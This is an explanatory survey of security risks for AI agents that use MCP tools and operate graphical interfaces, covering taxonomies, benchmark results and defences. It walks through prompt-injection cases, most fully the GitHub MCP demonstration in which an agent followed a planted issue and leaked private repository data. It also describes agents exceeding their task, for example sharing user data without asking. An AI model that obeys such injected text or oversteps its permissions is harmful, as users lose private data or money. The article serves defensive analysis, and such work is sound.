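An attacker who has influenced the model's context can also influence the arguments the model passes to tools. If a server inserts an argument into a system command without checking it, the attacker may be able to run commands on the server. A file tool that doesn't check the requested path may open files outside its permitted folder.

MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, which also stops some honest mistakes. In the specification's example, the server rejects a departure date in the past. But a date one week too late would pass, because it has the right format and is in the future. An account number that belongs to a different caterer would also pass.

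The July 2026 revision has given models more details to get right. Previously, a server could keep track of a client through a session identifier that the software managed. The revision removed these sessions, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model has to include in later calls. The protocol's developers argue in their account of the release candidate that this is often more powerful, because the model can reason about handles and combine them across tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, the model can also confuse one handle with another.

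According to the specification, a handle is "a name, not a capability". In Hardy's terms, it identifies the basket but doesn't grant the right to use it, so the server should check the caller's permission on every call. That check keeps one customer out of another's basket, but it doesn't detect when the model has put the right goods into the wrong one of the user's own baskets.

### Running under someone's authority

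A tool usually acts with credentials that someone else has given it. The NSA found that many MCP implementations require no authentication, and that those that do often fail to separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. Permissions also build up over time. Shen and colleagues describe a server that starts with read access to a user's code, gains write access for a new feature, and keeps it after the developers drop the feature. The unneeded write access does no harm until someone steals the server's credentials or manipulates the agent into using it.

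Login systems can also create a confused deputy. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one identity. After a user consents once, the service may store that consent. An attacker can then send the user a link that starts a login for the attacker's own client. Because the identity is the same, the service skips the consent page, and the authorisation goes to the attacker.

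Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several corrections to the login rules in the July revision. When a response names the login server that issued it, the client must check that name against the one it expected, and it must not reuse one login server's credentials with another. The NSA based its guidance on the November 2025 version, and its warnings about stolen session identifiers are partly out of date because the protocol no longer has sessions. The warnings still apply in a modified form to servers without authentication, which the revision allows, because anyone who obtains a handle can use it.

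People are already looking for exposed servers. *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a digest from the security vendor Adversa AI, cites an analysis of one modest web host's logs by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks. In two weeks, the host received about 200 requests from 49 addresses that probed for MCP servers, model services and agents' configuration files.

A tool call can cause an accident even when the credentials are correct. If a connection breaks before the server's answer arrives, the July revision requires the client to send the request again under a new number. If the payment server had already paid the caterer and doesn't recognise the repeat, it will pay twice. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't itself prevent a repeated operation from having a further effect, and that developers may overlook the problem.

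### Returning the result

An attacker's instructions can also reach the model through the output of a legitimate tool. Adversa AI summarises a 2026 demonstration against Microsoft's official server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. An attacker put invisible comments in the description of a proposed code change. The server returned them unaltered to an agent reviewing the change. The agent then ran automated jobs in other projects and leaked confidential pages from an internal wiki, using only permissions it had been granted.

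A result can also be wrong without any malicious intent. The calendar may still show the headcount from before two guests cancelled, and the assistant would then approve too large a bill. MCP lets a server declare the format of its results so that the client can check them, but this check only confirms that the headcount is a number, not that it is current.

### What happened in the GitHub demonstration

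In May 2025 Invariant Labs combined failures at several stages in one attack. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration GitHub account. It had a public code repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects and information about the owner. The researchers connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. The data then moved in four steps:

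1. The attacker opened an issue, which is a public bug report, on the game's repository. It contained instructions for an agent.
2. The owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The server returned them, and the attacker's text entered the model's context.
3. Following that text, the model used the same server to read data from the private repositories into its context.
4. The model opened a pull request, or proposed change, on the public repository and wrote the private information into it.

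Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the GitHub server had no bug. It worked with the user's account, so the agent could reach whatever the user could. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the attack an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. People often get this combination by using several servers together, but here one server supplied all three.

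The NSA attributes the leak to blanket permission across public and private repositories. Invariant Labs says that GitHub alone can't fix the problem on the server, and suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session. Either narrower credentials or the session rule would have kept the private repositories out of reach. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) described a different safeguard, which scans tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as credentials. This blocks one common kind of leak, but a salary and a plan to emigrate don't look like credentials and would probably get through.

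Later accounts make this demonstration sound like a real crime. Shen and colleagues write that attackers planted malicious files in public repositories, and their table marks the attack as "confirmed in production". Invariant Labs used an issue rather than a file, and the account and its contents were set up for the demonstration. The experiment is good evidence that the attack worked against a real product with a strong model of the time, but it doesn't show that a criminal stole anyone's data. OWASP's agentic top ten also lists a GitHub MCP exploit under ASI04, its supply chain entry. If this is the same exploit, it fits that category poorly because no component was compromised.

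### Three taxonomies written for MCP

The OWASP MCP Top 10 is unfinished. In late November 2026, its project page placed it in the third of five phases, "Beta Release and Pilot Testing", with a final release to follow. At least one entry has two names. The project page calls MCP06 "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", while Microsoft's *MCP06*, part of a guide to the list, calls it "Intent Flow Subversion". The first name describes how text reaches the model, and the second describes what happens next, when the agent abandons the user's goal for the attacker's, so teams that report incidents under MCP06 should record which name they used. OWASP also defines tool poisoning more broadly than Invariant Labs does, covering compromised tools and misleading outputs as well as tool descriptions.

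Shen and colleagues, who work at Vulcan Research, published MCP-38 in March 2026. They derived its 38 categories in four phases. They began by dividing MCP into four surfaces: the user's interactions, the client, the protocol and the server. For each, they considered what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the resulting threats with existing frameworks and research, merged those with the same cause and surface, and split those that needed different remedies. Next, they removed any threat for which they found no documented attack, whether in a laboratory or in real use. Finally, they grouped the rest by the kind of engineering that would address them:

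- **Manipulated meaning** has six categories, including poisoned descriptions, name collisions and preference manipulation.
- **Injection and broken boundaries** also has six, including command injection and harmful chains of harmless tools.
- **Identity, trust and supply chain** has twelve, including stolen credentials, impersonated servers and rug pulls.
- **Access control and drifting logic** has eight, including excessive permissions and users who tire of approving requests.
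- **Data leaks and resource abuse** has six, including the combination of harmless facts into a sensitive one.

The third phase is a sensible filter, but the published table makes it hard to check. For some categories, the only source listed is another taxonomy or a set of security recommendations, with no incident. The categories also overlap. MCP-12 covers instructions hidden in outside content that a tool returns, and MCP-20 covers instructions hidden in outside data that the agent reads through tools. These are nearly the same threat, but they are in different groups and have different remedies. Because the first phase considered only what an adversary could do, the scheme has no category for an agent that chooses the wrong tool by mistake or passes a valid but incorrect argument.

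The NSA guidance (2026), announced on 20 May, describes eight concerns and makes nine recommendations. Most of the concerns are weaknesses in design or operation rather than attacks, so the guidance covers accidents more easily than a list of attacks would. For example, a team might set up an unrestricted server for weather reports and later reuse it to process information about people at each location. An analyst using the NSA guidance would start with the server's configuration, rather than look for an attacker as they would with MCP-38.

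The table places the main entries at the stage where the trouble begins. Some could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Stage | OWASP MCP Top 10 | MCP-38 | NSA concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing | MCP03 tool poisoning; MCP04 supply chain; MCP09 shadow servers, set up without approval | Impersonated servers; poisoned descriptions and schemas; rug pulls | Poor approval workflows |
| Choosing | No separate entry | Name spoofing; cross-server shadowing; preference manipulation | Inconsistent behaviours |
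| Filling in arguments | MCP05 command injection | Command injection; access to files outside the permitted folder | Insecure handling of structured data |
| Running | MCP01 exposed secrets; MCP02 growing permissions; MCP07 weak authentication | Stolen credentials; confused deputy; excessive permissions | Access control; token and session security; misconfiguration |
| Returning results | MCP06 prompt injection; MCP10 over-shared context | Poisoned content; harmful tool chains; leaks through output | No separate concern, though poisoned output is among its real-world examples |
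| All stages | MCP08 missing logs | Invisible activity; exhausted resources | Missing logs; denial of service |

OWASP's list has the least coverage of risks that arise when the model chooses a tool. A team that uses it as a checklist could test every entry without checking whether two tools have the same name.

### Testing agents with malicious tools

In *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to malicious MCP services. The agents used eight models from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen series and ByteDance's Doubao series, and worked on 20 tasks in a simulated online shop and a crafting game. The researchers placed six attack prompts either in a service's description or in its responses, so each reported figure averages 240 trials.

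Plainly worded attacks had success rates ranging from 10% against Doubao-1.5-Pro to 67% against Qwen3-14B. The researchers then disguised the instructions in five ways. The results were mixed, although the researchers conclude that disguise raised success rates by a large margin. One method raised the rate against Qwen3-14B to 77%, but only one of the five did better against GPT-4o than the plain attack. One disguise never worked against OpenAI's o1, although the plain attack had succeeded in 22% of trials.

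The study is weaker as a measure of real damage. Fang and colleagues used a moderation system, which flags harmful text, to decide whether an attack had succeeded, so their rates measure how often a malicious service led an agent to produce harmful output, not how often it stole a file or moved money. They also report large effects on the agents' accuracy, but some figures in their discussion don't match those in their table. All eight models are well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work today.

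The detection test is more useful to designers. Three of the models judged whether a service was malicious, and all three recognised every plain attack. Every detection method tested, including two dedicated moderation systems, missed some of the disguised attacks. Using a model to review tool descriptions can therefore remove plain attacks, but the remaining descriptions may still be unsafe.

### Flaws in combinations of tools

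In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues scanned the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools to find flaws that arise only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. They had collected the servers between April and July 2025.

One example is a server with two tools. The first runs system commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. The second writes text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to save a forbidden command in a script, then use the first to run the script. The first tool allows this because it checks only the request to run the script, not the commands inside it. An ordinary scanner that follows connections in the code misses this vulnerability because neither tool's code refers to the other.

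The scanner SCAN-MCP uses a language model to find the code behind each tool and label where outside data enters and which operations could do damage. For each pair of tools on a server, the model assesses whether one could pass data to the other or prepare the conditions for it. Fixed rules then select chains of up to four tools that start from untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. For each of these chains, the model drafts an attack whose effect a person can check.

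The scan produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. The reports are unconfirmed, and Zha and colleagues warn against reading them as the number of real vulnerabilities. To check their reliability, they randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by programming language and source, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports from those servers in isolation. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains.

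They then tested whether the chains depended on combining tools. For each of the 19 confirmed chains, they tried to cause the same harm with the last tool alone, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, and failed every time. This is the study's strongest result because it shows that a reviewer could have tested those final tools separately under the same conditions and found them safe. Three existing scanners reported no chains in the sample. A language model that read the code without the rest of the system found six of the 19.

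The 19 chains came from nine of the 100 servers. That proportion is a better guide to how common the problem is than the total number of reports. The true figure may be higher, because Zha and colleagues confirmed eight more chains when they switched off some of their filters, though this also produced many more false alarms. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of the chain reports in the full scan but none in the sample, so the sample provides little evidence about large servers. The code dates from 2025, and some operators will have fixed their servers since then.

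Such flaws can go unrepaired because maintainers may not consider them their responsibility. For example, a widely used server for controlling web browsers had separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. Together, these tools could send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. When Zha and colleagues reported this, the maintainers first replied that it was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, they fixed it by changing how the upload tool handles files.

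The scan covered only chains within one server, but most users can connect an agent to several. Zha and colleagues found that most servers have fewer than ten tools. A server with nine tools has 72 ordered pairs to check. Checking ten such servers separately covers 720 pairs, but an agent connected to all ten has 90 tools and 8,010 pairs. Server operators can't review most of those pairs because they don't know which other servers the user has connected.

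## Risks where agents operate graphical interfaces

To pay through the caterer's web page, the office assistant must act as a computer-use agent. It takes a screenshot, works out what the boxes and buttons mean, and chooses where to click or what to type. A program then carries out the action by controlling the mouse and keyboard, and the assistant takes another screenshot to see the result. In *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the parts that do these jobs perception, brain and action.

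*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that receive only a screenshot, and respond with a position on it, with agents that also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields. An agent with a list can pick a number instead of working out a position. But some applications expose no reliable list, so designers who want an agent to work in any application tend to rely on screenshots.

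Agents are slow at operating graphical interfaces and still fail fairly often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

### What a click leaves out

A payment tool has a schema that lists its required inputs, so its server can reject a call with no payee. A click has no such schema, and a button labelled "Continue" might open the next page, accept a contract or send the money. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a click carries little meaning in itself but can still confirm a destructive operation. To interpret a log of clicks, a reviewer also needs to know what was on the screen at each click.

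The agent may also find content from several parties on one page. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible source of malicious instructions.

### Misread and misleading elements

Agents can make errors even when no one is attacking them. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues, they still struggle with small targets in high-resolution professional software and with mismatches between training and use, such as when an agent that learned from lists of page elements has to work from a streamed image. An agent that misreads a checkbox can turn a one-time payment into a monthly one.

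*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless-looking icons could cause such errors. The test used 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, each with an instruction and a known correct target. A language model proposed extra icons and positions for them, and a program pasted in similar icons from real applications without covering the target. The icons contained no instructions, so a filter for malicious commands would not have caught them. The search for distracting icons ran for up to five rounds of three tries, and each round built on the most distracting image so far.

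The researchers tested 19 models and counted an attack as successful if any click missed the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, was the most robust of the nine in their main comparison, but missed on about 22% of the screenshots, compared with about 3% when icons were chosen and placed at random. Two weaker agents, GUI-Owl-7B and OpenCUA-7B, missed on about half.

These rates overstate the practical danger. They come from tests that allowed up to 15 tries on a still image, by an attacker who knows the right answer and can put icons almost anywhere. Someone who buys an advertisement can't add a button to the toolbar. Many stray clicks would also do nothing, and a working agent looks at the screen again after each one. The clicks after the first success are better evidence that well-chosen icons attract clicks rather than just clutter the screen. In the two models that Yang and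 colleagues examined this way, between 15% and 23% of these later clicks landed on an added icon, compared with under 1% when the icons were random.

Website owners also deliberately mislead users through dark patterns, which are designs, such as disguised advertisements, that steer people into choices against their own interests. *SusBench* (2025) extends the study of dark patterns from people to computer-use agents. In an example from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an agent agreed to share its user's information for personalised advertising without asking the user. The site was working as its owner intended, and no outsider had tampered with the page.

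Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups that look routine, such as a notice that the user's session has expired, with a button to sign in again. The button led to an attacker's sign-in page, a page requesting permissions, or a file download. They combined six pop-ups with these three outcomes on copies of ten websites. With no defence, an agent using a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed the harmful action in 92.0% of runs when it had only screenshots, and in 89.3% when it also had a list of page elements. The list gave each button's label but not the address it linked to.

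### Content that people cannot see

An agent and its user can see different things on the same page, which is why Microsoft added a category for visual attacks in 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2025. Brave, a browser company, showed that the agent in Comet, a rival browser, could read text in a screenshot that was too faint for people to notice. The security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in an image that looked normal at full size, and the instructions appeared only when software shrank the image before passing it to a model.

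Other attacks alter part of an image, without using words, so that the pattern pushes the model toward an output the attacker chose. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests such patches on web pages while an agent carries out an ordinary task, such as installing a program. Across 600 online cases and control experiments, it records separately whether the model produced the attacker's text, whether that text became an action, and whether the action had the intended effect. Measuring only the model's output would count attacks that fail at a later step as successes. *MIRAGE* (2026) limits the attacker to one legitimate image area on an otherwise trusted page, which is closer to what an advertiser could control.

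*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that a new image attack could make leading commercial models produce exact harmful outputs, even though attackers can't inspect the models' internals. It found earlier methods much weaker against such models, and for some time it was unclear whether image attacks would work on them at all. Adding an image attack also made some text injections succeed that had failed on their own. Testing text and images separately would miss this effect.

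### Screens that change before the click

A desktop agent uses a screenshot to decide where to click, but the screen may change before it clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a gap of more than three seconds between the screenshot and the click. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because what a program checked may change before the program uses it.

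*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, so a click meant for "Cancel" lands on a button that has just appeared over it.
- The data changes while the button stays put. The assistant checks that the caterer's total is within budget, and the total rises before it clicks "Pay".
- Something expires, such as a one-time code, although the page looks almost the same.

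An attacker can cause these changes on purpose, but they also happen on ordinary pages, which load in pieces and move their contents around. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) connects clickjacking, a deliberate version, to the confused deputy problem. The agent clicks with the user's full authority, and the website cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

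### Harm from innocent instructions

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) tests how agents behave when the user asks for nothing harmful. It introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks that two experts wrote by hand for a simulated Ubuntu desktop. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent itself causes the harm, for example by sending someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

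Each agent tried each task three times, and the researchers counted the task as a failure if any run ended in harm. All six open models failed on more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0%; both date from 2025. These figures are somewhat higher than the failure rates for a single run. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks and in one or two runs on another 55, so its average rate for a single run was between 36% and 42%.

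When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started a task, they rarely stopped, even when the danger became apparent. Ding and colleagues found that dividing the work between models made this worse. In CoAct-1, one model splits the task into parts and another operates the screen. With GPT-5 splitting the tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet operating the screen, the failure rate rose to 92.7%, from 73.0% for Sonnet alone.

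To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused on its own but carried out within CoAct-1. Sonnet caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the user's original instruction again, since its refusals vary from run to run, and on 79.1% when given the list of subtasks instead. A step like "type the username" looks harmless without information about which site the login is for and why.

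The failures of the Claude models had different causes. In the code-injection tasks, both models read a project's instructions and ran its setup script without checking what the script contained. Fake pop-ups fooled Sonnet on 94% of tasks, while Opus often recognized them and failed on 44%. In other cases Opus understood what it was seeing and carried on, such as when it identified a site as a gambling platform and then wrote a trading guide for it. A more capable model may stop falling for fake pop-ups, but the gambling case depends on what the agent should refuse to do, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

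### Two ways to divide the subject

Chen, Wu and colleagues selected 124 papers from more than 700 and sorted the threats by origin. Eight are intrinsic to the agent: trouble understanding the interface, scheduling errors, misalignment, hallucination, too much context, social and cultural mistakes, slow responses, and faulty calls to other software. The other eight are extrinsic, meaning someone causes them: adversarial inputs, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety rules), attacks on memory, backdoors planted in training, conflicting signals that exploit gaps in reasoning, sabotage of the host system, and use of the agent to hack websites. The survey lists each threat's source and the part of the agent it affects.

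It also matches 14 defences to the threats. Five of the defences address prompt injection, but only one, monitoring the agent's output, addresses sabotage. The mapping lists limits on what the agent can do to its environment only as a defence against prompt injection, although a ban on deleting system files would also help against sabotage. The mapping covers defences that researchers have proposed, and Chen, Wu and colleagues did not test how well any of them work.

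Chen, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) classify problems by where and when they began. They use three layers, perception, decision and execution, and four stages: creation, when developers train the model; deployment, when someone connects it to accounts and tools; operation; and maintenance. They assign each problem to the earliest stage at which it arose or someone could have constrained it. A wrong click during operation may therefore belong to creation, if the training data was poor, or to maintenance, if the website's design has changed.

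They add three labels for how a failure happened. In *objective corruption*, the attacker's goal replaces the user's. In *environmental misbinding*, the agent keeps the user's goal, but the screen, the timing or its permissions cause it to take the wrong action. In *scope overreach*, the agent does more than the task requires. Their example is an agent that has to download one invoice and encounters a banner with an instruction to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files and needs no approval for the upload. Any of the three labels could apply, depending on what the agent was trying to do when it sent the extra data. An investigator would see the same missing files in each case, and the researchers acknowledge that telling the labels apart will require better records.

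Neither group classified all five kinds of failure described above, so some placements in this table are inferences from their definitions.

| Failure | Chen, Wu and colleagues | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misread button | Intrinsic: trouble understanding the interface | Perception; creation, or maintenance after a redesign |
| Hidden text or altered image | Extrinsic: prompt injection or adversarial input | Corrupted input during operation |
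| A site's own deceptive design | No clear place, since nobody is attacking the agent | Corrupted input during operation |
| Screen changes before the click | Intrinsic: slow response, with no matching attack | Execution during operation; environmental misbinding |
| Innocent instruction, harmful result | Intrinsic: misalignment | Operation, but no label fits an agent that did only what the user asked |

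The survey is the easier starting point for reading the research on a known attack. The 2026 framework is more useful after an incident because its stages correspond to people who can fix the problem, from the model's developers to whoever set the agent's permissions. However, its rule for assigning problems tends to favor the early stages. Narrower permissions could have limited almost any failure, so someone applying the rule strictly could blame deployment nearly every time.

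### Results for newer models

Many of the rates above are for small open models or models about a year old. Developers report lower rates in their own tests of later models, but those tests used different tasks.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to attacks through a graphical interface than in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

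By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A rate that low still matters because an attacker can put the same page in front of thousands of agents.

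In September 2026, OpenAI measured a broader category, unintended behaviour, on its internal test of computer-use safety. The rate fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. With Auto-Review, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Tenten, a site for developers, published these figures. Adding Auto-Review to the older model reduced unintended behaviour almost as much as switching to the newer model, so the software around a model can matter about as much as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

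The Anthropic results concern planted instructions, so they are a poor guide to how an agent handles a dark pattern, an outdated screenshot or an OS-BLIND task, where there may be no instruction to resist.

### Defences for screens

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes the most direct response to a changing screen, which is to take a fresh screenshot before each action and stop if the screen has changed in a suspicious way. Suspicious changes are hard to identify. Comparing every pixel catches a large overlay, but a harmless animation can trigger a false alarm. Comparing only the area around the target misses overlays elsewhere, and checking for new windows misses one that was already open but hidden. The proposal therefore combines several checks, with a limit of under half a second for each action. Visual comparison still can't detect changes that leave the page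 looking the same, such as a one-time code expiring or a button now leading to a different address.

Other defences try to recognise malicious content or unwise actions. Several almost completely stop older test pop-ups that openly state their malicious purpose, but Zhang and colleagues found that most did little or nothing against their own routine-looking pop-ups. SnapGuard, which looks for unusual visual patterns in screenshots, was the best defence they tried on screenshot-only agents, cutting the rate of harmful actions from 92.0% to 24.3%. When they let the attacker learn how each defence worked and revise each page over up to ten rounds, the rate rose to 78.3% against SnapGuard and averaged about 92% across all the defences.

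The researchers also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. It stopped every attack in the fixed set but flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the agent with a list. They did not report testing it against an attacker who adapts to it. Users who have to dismiss false alarms this often will probably switch the detector off.

Monitoring the agent throughout a task helps when the instructions are innocent, but it has a similar drawback. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, which checks the screen and the model's reasoning at each step, on 50 tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus had failed every time. It cut one open model's failure rate from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. It can't protect the Claude models because it has to rewrite a model's reasoning, which outside developers can't do with a closed model. Adding a safety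 instruction to the prompt lowered Opus's failure rate on the 50 tasks from 100% to 50% and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%.

In systems with several models, delegating work in larger pieces helps the model in charge recognize harmful tasks. In CoAct-1, that model refused five of 80 harmful tasks when it divided them into very small steps, and 15 when it had to describe each whole task at once. Writing out a full plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, made the risk easier to see, though the model still failed to refuse most of the tasks.

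A designer can also have the agent perform the most important actions without using the screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend using narrow operations that people can audit, where an application offers them, instead of unrestricted clicking. For example, a pop-up can't cover a payment tool with a fixed list of payees, although one mistaken call to the tool can do more damage than one stray click.

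## Sorting agents' actions by their consequences

A stray click, a mistaken tool call and a theft can all send money meant for the caterer to the wrong account. A taxonomy of attacks or faults would put them in three different categories, but the user loses the same sum each time and mainly wants to know whether the bank can recover it. Some researchers therefore sort actions by what they do, whom they affect and whether anyone can undo them. A designer can ask these questions before an agent acts, without knowing whether there is an attacker.

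### An impact taxonomy for phones

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, developed such a taxonomy at Apple and the University of Washington. They treat a series of taps that leads to a final step, such as filling in a form and submitting it, as one action. Their text mentions 35 specific categories, but their table contains 36:

| General category | Specific categories |
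|---|---|
| User intent | Find information; carry out a transaction (money, labour, virtual assets or physical objects); communicate; change settings; navigate or follow a tutorial |
| Impact on the interface | New appearance; updated content; move to another screen; controls switched on or off; feedback such as a pop-up |
| Impact on the user | New knowledge; changed assets (the same four kinds); changed behaviour; privacy and data sharing |
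| Impact on other users | Content shared with them; their data exposed; their opinion of the user changed |
| Reversibility | Instant, in one step; several steps; several steps within a time limit; different at different stages; impossible without outside help |
| Rollback effects | Full return to the initial state; traces remain, such as an editing history; new side effects, such as a confirmation email |
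| Idempotency (what repetition does) | Same effect each time; different effect each time; no further effect |
| Statefulness | Same effect in all conditions; depends on the current state; depends on outside or earlier states |
| Execution verification | The interface shows the result; only outside evidence does |
| Impact scope | Immediate; long-lasting or hard to notice; possible in the future |

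The researchers' first draft had only five general categories: intent, interface, user, reversibility and frequency. They revised it through four one-hour workshops with 12 experts from a large technology company. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and considered which actions they would want to confirm.

The discussions added other people, labour and physical objects to the taxonomy's list of things an action can change. Other people were included because a recipient can't "unsee" a sensitive message. Idempotency replaced frequency, which matters when an agent repeats a payment because it never received confirmation of the first. Statefulness covers cases such as a bank login from abroad that triggers extra checks. Execution verification covers cases such as a phone command to turn off a garden watering system, where the user may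 not find out that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

The part of the taxonomy on reversibility changed most. The draft had three levels: actions that can be undone instantly, actions that take several steps to undo, and actions that can't be undone without outside help. The experts pointed out that some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only about two minutes, and that an order becomes harder to cancel once it ships. They also separated how hard an action is to undo from what effects remain after it is undone.

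### Cancelling an order before and after shipment

Suppose the office assistant has bought a coffee machine, and the user says, "Cancel that order." Cancelling undoes the purchase, but it is also an action with its own consequences. The table applies the taxonomy to a cancellation one minute after the purchase and to one after shipment, assuming ordinary shop rules.

| | One minute after ordering | After shipment |
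|---|---|---|
| Impact on the user | A refund and no machine | A later refund, the work of sending the machine back and perhaps a postage charge |
| Impact on others | Almost none | A courier and the shop have to handle the parcel |
| Reversing the cancellation | Order again, while stock and price last | Possible only with the shop's help once the parcel is on its way back |
| Statefulness | Depends on whether the shop has dispatched the order | Depends on the shop's return rules and the machine's condition |
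| Verification | The shop's page confirms it | The user has to wait for the refund |

The taxonomy describes these differences but has no rule for when an agent should ask. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, supply one. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

- **No effect:** the agent may act alone.
- **Restorable:** the agent may act, then tell the user.
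- **Compensable:** a further step can reach an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost. The agent should ask or stay within a budget that the user has already approved.
- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent should ask every time.
- **Irreversible:** the agent should never act on its own authority.

The early cancellation is compensable, because the user can buy the machine again. The user's request already authorises it, so a second approval would add little. The late cancellation is hard to recover from and involves a return, which the word "cancel" doesn't describe, so the assistant should explain the return and its likely cost, then ask for approval. If cancelling was the assistant's own idea, perhaps because it found a cheaper machine, it should ask in both cases unless the user has given it a budget for such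 decisions.

Two details could change this result. If the machine was the last one in a sale, even the early cancellation may be impossible to remedy, so the assistant should ask the user first. The order may also ship while the assistant is working, so the assistant needs to check the order's status immediately before cancelling.

The same reasoning applies to the original purchase. Telling the user afterwards is a useful safeguard only if the message arrives while cancellation is still easy. If the user has half an hour to cancel, a summary at the end of the day would be too late.

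### Labels for tools

A designer may want to label a tool once instead of classifying every action. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, reports on a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to do this. They identified seven approaches:

- **Functionality:** what the tool lets the agent do
- **Access patterns:** whether it reaches outside resources and can change them
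- **Risk:** how severe the possible harm is, whether effects linger or compound, and whether the action is reversible
- **Reliability:** whether the tool works consistently and whether a given model can use it consistently
- **Modality:** whether the agent uses it through text, robot commands or another form
- **Monitoring:** how easily people can observe its effects
- **Autonomy:** how much discretion the agent has in using it

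NIST's list includes some questions that the phone taxonomy lacks, such as whether the tool is dependable. NIST calls an action "stateful" if its effects linger or compound, while Zhang, Schoop and colleagues use the term for an action whose effect depends on existing conditions. A team that combines the two schemes should give these properties separate names.

NIST also offers a simple grid that classifies tools by their permissions and the trustworthiness of their environment. A research agent that only reads the open internet works in an untrusted environment but can't change it, whereas a computer-use agent there can encounter hostile content and act on it. NIST acknowledges that a tool's risk depends on how people deploy it, so no label can be complete.

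The Model Context Protocol's hints are yes-or-no labels of this kind. They cover whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a tool has no hints, an application should assume the most dangerous answer to each. A tool for cancelling orders has the same hints before and after shipment. The hints also can't indicate that an action is refundable for a fee. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own five classes, no combination produced "compensable".

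### What it takes to undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email to an outsider fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, even if the recipient hasn't read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can restore only in part. For example, deleting the conversation in which the assistant sent an email leaves the copy in the recipient's inbox.

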